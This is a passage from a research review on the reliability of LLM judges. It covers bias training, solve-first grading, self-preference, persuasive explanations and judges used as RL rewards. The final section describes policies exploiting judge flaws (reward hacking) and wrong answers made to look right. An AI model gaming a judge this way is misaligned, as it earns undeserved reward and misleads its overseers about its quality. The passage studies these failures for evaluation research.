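For the reasoning judge, the bias pairs cost 0.7 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on JudgeBench and 2.5 on RM-Bench. Adding more of them made things worse. With as many bias pairs as ordinary ones, RewardBench accuracy fell to 75.2%, while the bias sensitivity rate was no lower, at 11.9%. (The scalar judges' benchmark scores look better partly because the reasoning judges had to be right in both orders.)

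Without bias pairs, the reasoning judge was about 10 points less sensitive to cues than the scalar judge, but with them the difference was only 1.4 points. Reasoning may therefore be most useful against biases that the training doesn't target. However, the two kinds of judge also differ in the other ways already noted, so we can't attribute all 10 points to reasoning.

These results also make the earlier comparison of judges that started from different reasoning traces look less certain. The rate was 15.1% with two bias pairs for every four ordinary ones, higher than with either one or three. There is no obvious reason for this, so it may be chance variation between training runs. If so, chance can move the rate by about four points, as much as the best traces lowered it compared with training on verdicts alone.

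A more serious problem is that both judges trained on bias pairs seem to have learned to treat a cue as a sign of a bad answer. Their accuracy rose by about 5 points when the cues were added, but it would have stayed the same if they had ignored the cues. In both the training and the test, cues such as padding, citations and confident wording were on the worse answer, so a judge could score well by penalizing them. Such a judge might reject a good answer for citing a source, as Lukassen and colleagues' judges did.

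### Making the cue uninformative

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, designed their training to prevent this kind of overcorrection. They trained Qwen3-4B on two-option exam questions rather than pairs of answers to judge. Each question included a claim that a majority favoured one option. The claim favoured the right option in half of the questions and the wrong one in the other half, so it carried no information about which option was right.

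Their reward had an extra penalty for following a misleading majority and a bonus for resisting it, but no bonus for agreeing with a correct majority. After training, accuracy with a misleading majority rose from 70.1% to 83.3% on subjects the model had not trained on. Accuracy with a correct majority also rose, from 83.8% to 91.9%, so the model had not simply learned to disagree.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained another version only on misleading majorities. With two options, a model can get all of these questions right by choosing the option the majority rejects. This version kept 84.2% of its answers when the majority was wrong, up from 63.6% before training, but when the majority was right, the share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. Zhou and colleagues' stylistic cues allow the same shortcut, because the answer with the cue is always the worse one.

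When Wang and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, the model was about as biased as before training. All the versions trained by reinforcement learning could reason before answering, so this is good evidence that learning to reason towards correct answers doesn't by itself remove the influence of a claimed majority. Adding the bias penalty did reduce the bias, at least for this small model and this task.

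Some of the resistance carried over to cues the model had not seen in training. With a misleading distraction, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%, although the improvement for expert claims was small. Position bias did not improve. Before training, the model was right on 93.2% of questions when the correct option came first and 47.7% when it came second. After training, the figures were 90.4% and 40.9%. A single prompt doesn't reveal the effect of order, but J1's both-orders reward can account for it because the reward depends on the verdicts from two prompts.

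## Does it help a judge to solve the problem before grading?

Solving the problem before grading, as RM-R1 does for maths and code, helps when the judge's answer is right, but a wrong answer can make the verdict worse than if the judge had no solution.

### From reference answers to solving in the trace

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. They gave it ten maths questions, each with answers from two weaker models shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, the number fell to 6. But GPT-4's working often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading, apparently because that answer was already in the prompt. So they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put its solution into the judging prompt as a reference.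 The number fell to 3, although this further drop could easily be chance.

Many judges now solve the problem within their reasoning trace, with the candidate's answer in view. The judging prompt in *J-Zero* (2026), for example, tells the judge to work out maths answers itself and then check the candidate's.

Solving the problem first should reduce bias because it gives the judge a solution to compare with the candidate's answer. A confident tone or a fake citation can't influence a solution that the judge wrote without seeing that answer. A judge that solves the problem in its reasoning trace loses some of this protection, because it has already read the candidate's answer.

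Judges might also benefit from checking the candidate answer first. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding one, just as substituting a number into an equation is easier than solving it. Checking even a wrong candidate may reveal a condition that the model would have overlooked. The paper's argument concerns models that solve problems, not judges. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) adds that a verifier can overturn a correct answer if it merely writes another fluent solution, so it recommends checking the candidate's own working. Apart from the 20 trials in 2023, direct comparisons of judges that solve before and after seeing the candidate are hard to find, so the better order is still unclear.

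### What a wrong solution costs

Suppose a judge correctly solves 70 of 100 problems and accepts only answers that match its own. It grades every answer to those 70 correctly. On the other 30, it rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own.

Let $j$ be the share of problems that the judge gets wrong, $q$ the share that both the judge and the candidate get wrong, and $m$ the share of those shared failures in which they give the same wrong answer. Then

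$$\text{correct answers rejected} = j - q, \qquad \text{wrong answers accepted} = mq$$

The table applies this to three candidates that each solve 70 of the 100 problems. The correlation is between the judge's errors and the candidate's. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judge and the candidate fail on the same problems.

| Candidate | Error correlation | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score from the judge |
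|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the judge | 0 | 9 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 49 |
| Similar to the judge | 0.52 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Copy of the judge | 1 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

The three candidates are equally good, but their scores range from 49 to 100. A perfect candidate would score only 70, below the one that resembles the judge. The judge makes 21, 25 and 30 mistakes in the three cases, which looks reasonable by count alone, but the mistakes favour candidates that resemble the judge. Its lack of skill at solving the problems therefore biases its grading.

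Real judges usually stick to their own answers less strictly than the judge in this example. A judge may correct its own mistake after reading a better solution, or reject a candidate's working even though the final answers match. The example applies to the extent that a judge grades by its own answer.

### How similar are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially when the models are accurate or share a developer or architecture. So although better judges make fewer mistakes, those mistakes are more likely to match those of other good models.

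*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how similar different models' solutions were and found that verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions were similar to their own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from checking those of a different model family.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

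$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5.

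These figures concern mistakes in judging, not in solving, and some of the shared "mistakes" may come from debatable labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause, along with shared training and a tendency to read criteria too literally. Even at high effort, the LLM judges in that study repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model that writes no reasoning, so more reasoning didn't make their errors independent of that model's.

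### Grading questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) directly tested how a judge's own solution affects its grading. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions. Forty of the questions were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and the other 160 were new questions about business and finance. Three analysts labelled each answer as correct or incorrect with the help of a human-written solution.

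MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. In one, GPT-4 gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, they chose between a correct and an incorrect answer with no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or a human-written reference. The judges could reason before every verdict, and the final verdict was the majority of five. The comparison therefore measures what a separate solution adds to a judge that already reasons.

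The table gives agreement with the human labels as Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each cell lists the results with no reference, with the judge's own reference and with a human reference.

| Judge | Questions the judge answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78, 0.86, 0.92 | 0.30, 0.16, 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79, 0.86, 0.93 | 0.39, 0.35, 0.92 |
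| Phi 4 | 0.67, 0.88, 0.91 | −0.08, −0.08, 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65, 0.69, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31, 0.53, 0.77 | 0.13, 0.02, 0.56 |

All five judges did better with their own reference on questions they could answer, but on questions they couldn't, four did worse and one stayed the same. GPT-4o's drop from 0.30 to 0.16 means it went from getting roughly 65% of pairs right to 58%, where guessing would get 50%. Each judge's drop is within or close to its margin of error, so the evidence is mainly that four judges got worse and none improved.

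The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder to grade anyway. But a human reference raised GPT-4o's agreement on those questions to 0.83, so most of the pairs could be judged with the right solution at hand. When each model graded the questions it had failed itself, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references also did much better than GPT-4o with its own references.

When the judges graded one answer at a time, their own references had no consistent effect. On the questions they had failed, two judges improved and three got slightly worse. Human references still helped every judge.

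Krumdick and colleagues also gave judges references that were deliberately wrong. These led the judges to reject many correct answers, but a reference answer to an unrelated question did not. A plausible wrong solution can therefore be worse than an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's references worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed they were correct, so correctness mattered more than who wrote them.

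The judges were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. This preference was stronger when they graded with their own references than with none, as expected from the worked example. Human references reduced it.

### Does being able to solve a problem make a judge good at grading it?

*JudgeBench* (2024) was an early attempt to test judges on correctness rather than style, using difficult questions in areas such as maths and code. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), even GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing. Krumdick and colleagues note that judges did poorly on it even when given reference answers they had written themselves, which makes sense if many of the questions were too hard for them.

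A model's ability to solve problems roughly limits how well it can judge answers to them, but judges don't always reach that limit. *S2J* (2025) found that models with similar solving ability judged about equally well, yet often misjudged answers to problems they could solve. The paper calls this the solve-to-judge gap. Solving the problem before grading should narrow the gap, because it makes the judge use its solving ability.

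*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges on 21 tasks, comparing whether each judge could solve a question with how well it judged answers to that question. The two initially appeared strongly linked. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% when judging answers to questions it had solved and 33% on those it had not.

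But much of that gap can come from the candidates. Questions that the judge solves tend to be easy, so most candidates get them right too. If a judge accepts every answer and a share $p$ of the answers is correct, its F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which is 89% for $p = 0.8$ and 33% for $p = 0.2$. A judge that checked nothing could therefore produce the same gap. The judges did lean this way, since on average they called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers were correct. After allowing for whether the candidate was right, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between solving and judging.

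Giving judges their own answers as references raised that correlation by 0.35 on average. This helps when choosing a judge, because its solving ability becomes a better guide to its judging ability. But a higher correlation doesn't by itself mean that the judge became more accurate. The strict judge in the worked example would also show a strong correlation, partly because it grades badly on the problems it can't solve.

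### Preferring its own wrong answers

A judge has the strongest reason to favour its own solution when that solution is one of the answers it is grading. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths, factual and coding questions. (This team is different from the ones behind RM-R1 and JudgeLRM.)

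Much of the self-preference was justified. When only one of the two maths answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Stronger models tended to show more of it, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

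They then tested whether reasoning reduces it. The table shows the average harmful self-preference for five sizes of model.

| Questions | No reasoning | Chain of thought | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual (MMLU) | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The first two columns can be compared fairly directly, because the same models judged the same answers. Chain of thought reduced harmful self-preference in all 15 combinations of model and subject. The last column is weaker evidence, because its models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and judged their own, different mistakes. The further drop could come from the training or from mistakes that were easier to spot. Some of the maths figures also seem to be based on only a few pairs.

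A lower figure doesn't always mean the judge chose the right answer. Judges could declare a tie, and Chen and colleagues also recorded a tie when a judge picked a different winner after the order of the answers was swapped. Reasoning could therefore have reduced harmful self-preference partly by producing more ties.

It's also unclear how much of this is a preference for the judge's own writing. A judge that makes a mistake while solving a problem may accept the same mistake from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a fair test needs comparisons that include none of the judge's own answers, because a judge's preferences may depend on whether it could do the task. If so, some apparent self-preference is judgment error. That would explain why reasoning helped more in maths and code than on factual questions, since reasoning lets a judge redo a calculation but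 doesn't supply facts it doesn't know.

These results also fit the earlier finding that raising the effort level of two proprietary judges did not reduce self-preference. Some reasoning may help a judge find its mistake, but adding more may only lead it back to the same answer.

### Overruling the answer key

A judge's own answer can bias its grading even when the prompt supplies a different answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. A judge that followed the instruction would accept answers matching the new reference and reject those matching the original.

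Some of the new answers were plausible alternatives, such as one famous goalkeeper in place of another. Others were random answers of the same type, so the new answer to a question about goalkeepers might be someone who never played football. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost after the swap, with the standard prompt and then with a chain of thought.

| Question set | Random swap | Plausible swap |
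|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 37.3, 40.3 | 13.0, 8.1 |
| SciQ | 48.7, 66.2 | 22.0, 17.8 |
| PopQA | 27.1, 15.7 | 10.9, 2.3 |
| FreshQA | 32.8, 35.0 | 8.4, 2.1 |

Chain of thought helped GPT-4o follow plausible references on all four sets but made it worse at following random ones on three of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes a judge rely more on its own beliefs when the reference strongly conflicts with them. When the new reference matched what the judge already believed, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared.

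Models trained to reason did much better. On SciQ with random swaps, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost 2.3. The two Qwen versions were trained differently, so the reasoning trace may not be the only cause of the gap between them.

A judge is sometimes right to overrule a reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw a judge identify a reference as wrong and grade the answer correctly anyway. But overruling does harm when the reference is right and the judge is wrong, which may happen when facts have changed since the judge's training.

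### When to use solve-first grading

Solve-first grading is most reliable when a question has one checkable answer that the judge can usually find, as in much of school maths. Two correct programs may have hardly a line in common, so when grading code the judge has to compare what they do rather than how they look. If a question has four equally good answers and the judge has found only one, strict matching rejects the other three.

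An essay has no single correct version, so a judge that first writes its own and treats it as the standard will favour essays written the way it writes. The *J-Zero* prompt avoids this by having the judge work out its own answer only in maths. For writing, the judge considers constraints, coherence, craft and originality. A judge can still use a draft only as a reminder of what the instruction requires. Zeng and colleagues found that references written by the judge helped overall when it checked whether answers followed instructions.

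Errors are harder to guard against on questions beyond the judge's ability, because the judge may be unable to tell a wrong solution from a right one. A high average benchmark score offers little protection, since the judge will fail mostly on the hardest questions, which are often the ones that separate the best candidates. For those questions, the results from Krumdick and colleagues support having a person check the reference before the judge uses it.

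## Do reasoning judges give undue credit to text that looks like reasoning?

Reading a candidate's reasoning can help a judge find a mistake, but wrong answers often come with reasoning that reads well. A judge may then credit an answer for sounding carefully considered rather than for being correct.

### "Let me think about it"

In the 2025 tests described earlier, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek's models favoured the second of two answers more strongly when the phrase "let me think about it", which contains no reasoning, was placed between them. They call this superficial reflection bias and suspect that it comes from training texts in which reasoning precedes the conclusion. A model trained on that pattern might treat the first answer as a step in the reasoning and the second as the conclusion.

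The effect also appeared in DeepSeek-V3, which judged without reasoning first. This suggests that the bias isn't specific to reasoning judges and that turning off the reasoning trace wouldn't remove it. The result is still consistent with the hypothesis, which is about what a model has read rather than whether it writes a trace.

But the experiment has no control phrase. In the same study, a sentence about hiking also changed verdicts, so part of the effect could come from any interruption. The full phrase also began with "wait", which often introduces a correction, so the models may have read it as withdrawing the first answer. A neutral sentence of the same length between the answers would have helped separate these explanations.

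### When shown reasoning is good evidence

A judge can have a good reason to change its verdict after reading a candidate's reasoning. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a question about when Toyota first came to the United States. The reference answer is 1957, but Qwen3-8B answered 1958. Its trace mentions that some sources give 1957, which a judge shown only the answer would not see, so a judge that becomes less confident after reading the trace is responding to evidence.

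How far the judge should move depends on how much likelier the reasoning $r$ is to accompany a correct answer than a wrong one:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid r)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(r \mid \text{correct})}{P(r \mid \text{wrong})}$$

If a model writes equally fluent reasoning for its correct and wrong answers, fluency leaves the last ratio at 1 and shouldn't affect the verdict. An error in the reasoning should lower the ratio, but not to zero, because, as Tu and colleagues point out, models trained only to reach correct answers sometimes do so by flawed reasoning. They also doubt that a judge can assess a long argument if it can't tell whether the conclusion is right.

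Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, can help to separate good use of evidence from undue deference. Let $H$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. With $z$ as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function,

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones, and $c$ measures how strict it is. They correspond roughly to sensitivity and push in the earlier model. A judge that uses reasoning well as evidence should have a higher $d'$, while one that merely defers to it will have a lower $c$ because it accepts more answers, whether or not they are correct.

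### The same answers with and without their reasoning

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 500 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Ten judges then said whether each answer was correct, once after seeing only the answer and once after also seeing the reasoning trace behind it. The judges had no reference answers. Only 116 of the 500 answers (23.2%) were correct.

The table shows results for six of the judges. Each cell gives the figure without the reasoning first, then the figure with it. The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, and the $d'$ values are calculated from the published percentages.

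| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2%, 65.8% | 3.6%, 1.0% | 1.0, 0.7 |
| GLM4-32B | 47.2%, 64.0% | 0.8%, 0.2% | 1.5, 1.4 |
| GLM4-Z1-32B (trained to reason) | 14.8%, 43.8% | 5.8%, 3.4% | 1.5, 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4%, 22.0% | 2.6%, 4.0% | 1.7, 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6%, 18.0% | 2.0%, 5.8% | 1.5, 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.0%, 5.8% | 2.2%, 10.2% | 1.9, 1.6 |

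Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of the wrong answers when shown the reasoning, up from 50% without it. Showing Claude the reasoning instead raised its agreement with the labels from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning as evidence.

The values of $d'$ cast doubt on that conclusion because they fell for all ten judges, although with so few correct answers some of the smaller falls could be due to chance. Claude accepted fewer wrong answers, but it also went from rejecting 9% of the correct answers to rejecting 44%. It became stricter, which can raise agreement with the labels when three in four answers are wrong. A judge that rejected everything would agree with them 76.8% of the time. Claude's improvement may also be specific to this set of answers. When Qwen3-32B wrote the answers, Claude accepted very few wrong ones either way, 1.6% without the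 reasoning and 1.4% with it.

GLM4-Z1-32B, which was trained to reason, accepted fewer wrong answers than the related GLM4-32B, both with and without the reasoning. But seeing the reasoning raised its acceptance rate for wrong answers by 29.0 points, compared with 16.8 for GLM4-32B. GLM4-32B already accepted most of the wrong answers, so its rate had less room to rise, but the shift in $z(F)$ was also larger for GLM4-Z1-32B (1.05 against 0.68). Without the reasoning, the two models were equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and GLM4-Z1-32B was just stricter. With the reasoning, GLM4-Z1-32B was clearly worse than GLM4-32B at telling them apart.

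These results don't show what happens when a judge reasons before its verdict, because Tu and colleagues told every judge to give only its verdict. Even GLM4-Z1-32B, which was trained to reason, judged without reasoning first. Its training didn't keep other models' reasoning from swaying it, but writing out its own reasoning first might have.

In a related test that comes a little closer to a judge working out its own answer, Tu and colleagues had models answer a question and then immediately say whether the answer was correct. On another set of questions, Qwen3-8B accepted its own wrong answers about as often in this setting (30.8% of all answers) as when it judged them separately with the reasoning in view (30.9%).

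Even the strong judges did badly when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1. The wrong answers Claude accepted rose from 6.2% to 33.8% of all answers, and those GPT-4o accepted rose from 9.2% to 46.8%. Claude's $d'$ fell from 2.6 to 0.4, so it became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, in addition to the change in its strictness. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong, but they didn't test this separately.

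In maths, a judge can seem to benefit from seeing the reasoning behind an answer just by becoming more lenient. On the easy word problems of GSM8K, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement with the labels from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it did so by making the model accept 99% of the answers. On a set of harder problems with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers, seeing the reasoning lowered the judge's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

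### Irrelevant facts in the reasoning

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues edited the traces. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These interrupt the reasoning without making it less accurate. In another version, they made one of the statements false by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers each judge accepted on a set where 44.8% were correct.

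| Judge | No reasoning | Original reasoning | True statements at the start | One false statement at the start | True statements at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.0% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% |

Adding four irrelevant sentences to the start of the reasoning cancelled the whole boost it had given Qwen3-8B's verdicts. This supports the view that judges credit reasoning for being fluent. But the added sentences also make the reasoning less relevant and rather strange, so fluency may not be the only thing that changed.

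The stronger judges overreacted. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1.0% of the answers after the edit, so it rejected at least 97% of the correct ones. The experimenters added the same facts about the Earth whether or not the answer was correct, so these were no evidence about the answer, though some suspicion might be reasonable if a real model interrupted its reasoning this way. A judge that penalises clumsy reasoning this heavily is still responding to how the reasoning reads.

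The evidence on factual accuracy is weaker. Making one statement false lowered acceptance by 2 points for Qwen3-8B and 5 for GPT-4o, but not for the other two judges. Adding more false statements had no consistent effect. The false statements were irrelevant to the question, so the test can't show whether judges notice a false step that the answer depends on.

### Plausible explanations of images

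*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger experiment that kept the answers fixed and varied only the explanations. The 14 judges saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The main set had 96 wrong and 84 correct answers about medical images, charts and other pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers and explanations.

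| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

A plain explanation of why a wrong answer might be right lowered the rate at which judges rejected it by about 13 points. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery and threats, lowered it by about as much. Across those techniques, the amount of persuasive rhetoric did not correlate with the effect.

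The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so they had become more lenient. Cai and colleagues found that the explanations lowered the judges' threshold for accepting an answer ($c$) by about 0.4 on average. The judges' ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones ($d'$) rose by less than 0.1, which is indistinguishable from no change. Accepting more correct answers almost made up for accepting more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points and would not have revealed the problem on its own.

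Judges have given false credit to content-free reasoning phrases in other tests, but generic filler made the judges in this test slightly more likely to reject an answer. Reasoning borrowed from another question made them much more likely to reject it. These judges gave undue credit only to explanations that supported the answer they were judging.

Knowing the right answer only partly protected judges from being persuaded by explanations for wrong ones. In a separate test on 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, but only 77% after reading a persuasive one.

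Two recent proprietary judges instead rejected more wrong answers when a plain explanation was included. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini became stricter by about the same amount when the text was only filler, so it seems to have ignored what the explanations said. Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, as a judge should if it uses explanations as evidence. But filler also improved Luna's $d'$, a measure of that ability, and on a second set of images Luna rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when they came with an explanation (70.8%, down from 75.0%).

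### Judges that reason before reading the explanation as proof

Cai and colleagues ran the main test with the judges' own reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. They then had six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, reason step by step before giving a verdict. The table shows average ratings from 0 (definitely incorrect) to 100 (definitely correct). Each cell gives the rating without an explanation, then with a plain one.

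| Judging method | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55.5, 69.6 | 68.5, 83.3 |
| Reasoning first | 61.9, 73.4 | 74.6, 85.6 |

Adding an explanation raised the ratings of wrong answers by 14.1 points when the models judged directly and by 11.5 when they reasoned first, so by this measure reasoning made them slightly less susceptible. But reasoning also made them more lenient even without an explanation, so wrong answers with an explanation still got higher ratings than under direct judging. Nor did reasoning widen the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers, which, with an explanation, was 13.7 points for direct judging and 12.2 for reasoning first.

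This is the most direct evidence on whether reasoning before scoring keeps a judge from giving undue credit to text that looks like reasoning. It suggests that reasoning first helps only slightly, but it covers only fairly small models that were prompted to reason. A frontier model trained to reason might do better.

The effect was stronger when the answer and its explanation were in a single response, which is how chatbots usually write. In that format, a plain explanation raised the direct judges' ratings of wrong answers by 22.7 points, so a model trained against such a judge might earn more reward by writing good explanations for its wrong answers.

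### Stories by reasoning models

Judges may favour a reasoning model's writing even when they can't see its reasoning. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each pair written from the same premise. GPT-5 and GPT-4o wrote 40 of the pairs, one story each, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the other 20 in the same way. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. A group of LLM judges scored each story separately for qualities such as empathy and authenticity, and the story with the higher average score won.

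The judges preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, while the students gave it only 55.2% of their votes. In the 20 DeepSeek pairs, the judges chose R1 19 times, but the students leaned slightly towards the non-reasoning model, giving R1 42.9% of their votes.

The two overall percentages aren't strictly comparable, because one counts pairs and the other counts individual votes. If each student independently had a 55.2% chance of choosing the reasoning model's story, a majority of the seven would choose it about 61% of the time, which is still far below 59 out of 60.

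It is less clear that the judges were wrong, because the students agreed with one another barely more often than chance, so there was no human consensus to compare the judges with. The judges' near-unanimity also came from fairly small differences in score. R1's average advantage was only 0.21 on a five-point scale, but it won almost every comparison because it scored slightly higher in almost every pair.

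The result also doesn't show that the judges gave credit for reasoning, because the researchers removed R1's thinking from its stories and the judges saw only the finished fiction. The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning, especially GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Most of the judges were Llama models from before reasoning models became common, and some judges were prompted to reason first while others scored directly, so the study can't show that reasoning before scoring caused the preference.

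Sentence length may explain part of it. The judges tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, so the judges' preference for R1 over V3 must have another cause, which the study did not identify.

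## What happens when a reasoning judge supplies the reward in training?

Most of the tests described so far show a judge a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the answers change because the model being trained (the policy) gradually produces more of whatever the judge overrates.

### Why a high test score may not be enough

A flaw that hardly shows on a test set can matter a great deal in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a policy's answers have a defect that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time. On a test of 1,000 such answers, the flaw causes nine mistakes and costs the judge 0.9 points of accuracy. But if the policy writes 256 answers at each training step, it earns an undeserved reward about

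$$256 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 2.3$$

times per step, and more often as the defect spreads. The effect is stronger on hard prompts, where the defective answer may be the only one of the policy's attempts to earn a reward. In a group of eight attempts, GRPO then gives it an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 1 if half the group had earned the reward.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested whether this product predicts which flaw a policy will exploit. It did so in all 12 of the main training runs where exploitation occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only 6. The judge's accuracy was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard prompts, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. However, the researchers had planted the flaws in the policies beforehand,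 and without planting, no policy exploited the judge within 300 steps.

Fixed tests still give some indication of how easily a judge will be fooled during training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained small policies against direct judges that answered yes or no to whether a maths solution was correct. Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones at the start were generally fooled less by the end. When the larger policy trained against a 7B judge, the judge came to accept 54% of its wrong answers, compared with 98% for a 1.5B judge from the same family. But none of the 12 pairings of policy and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 points, while rewarding the larger policy directly for correct answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points.

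### Direct and reasoning judges in the same experiment

The fullest comparison of direct and reasoning judges as rewards comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, a strong open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. The experiment had four steps:

1. The strong judge, reasoning at high effort, scored answers to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
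2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce the scores. The direct judges learned from the scores alone. The reasoning judges first imitated the strong judge's reasoning traces as well, then went through reinforcement learning, which mainly fixed badly formatted output.
3. Each judge supplied the reward for policies trained from three small chat models, for up to 1,200 steps.
4. At intervals, the strong judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

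Nearly all the policies ended up with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, but the strong judge's scores differed depending on whether a policy had trained with a reasoning judge or a direct one. With direct judges of every size, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, the strong judge's scores rose and then fell sharply. A larger direct judge usually delayed the fall and raised the peak. The scores still fell when the researchers penalised the policy for drifting from its starting model, at all four penalty strengths they tried.

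When reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters supplied the reward, the scores from the strong judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The same contrast appeared with judges that compared two answers instead of scoring one.

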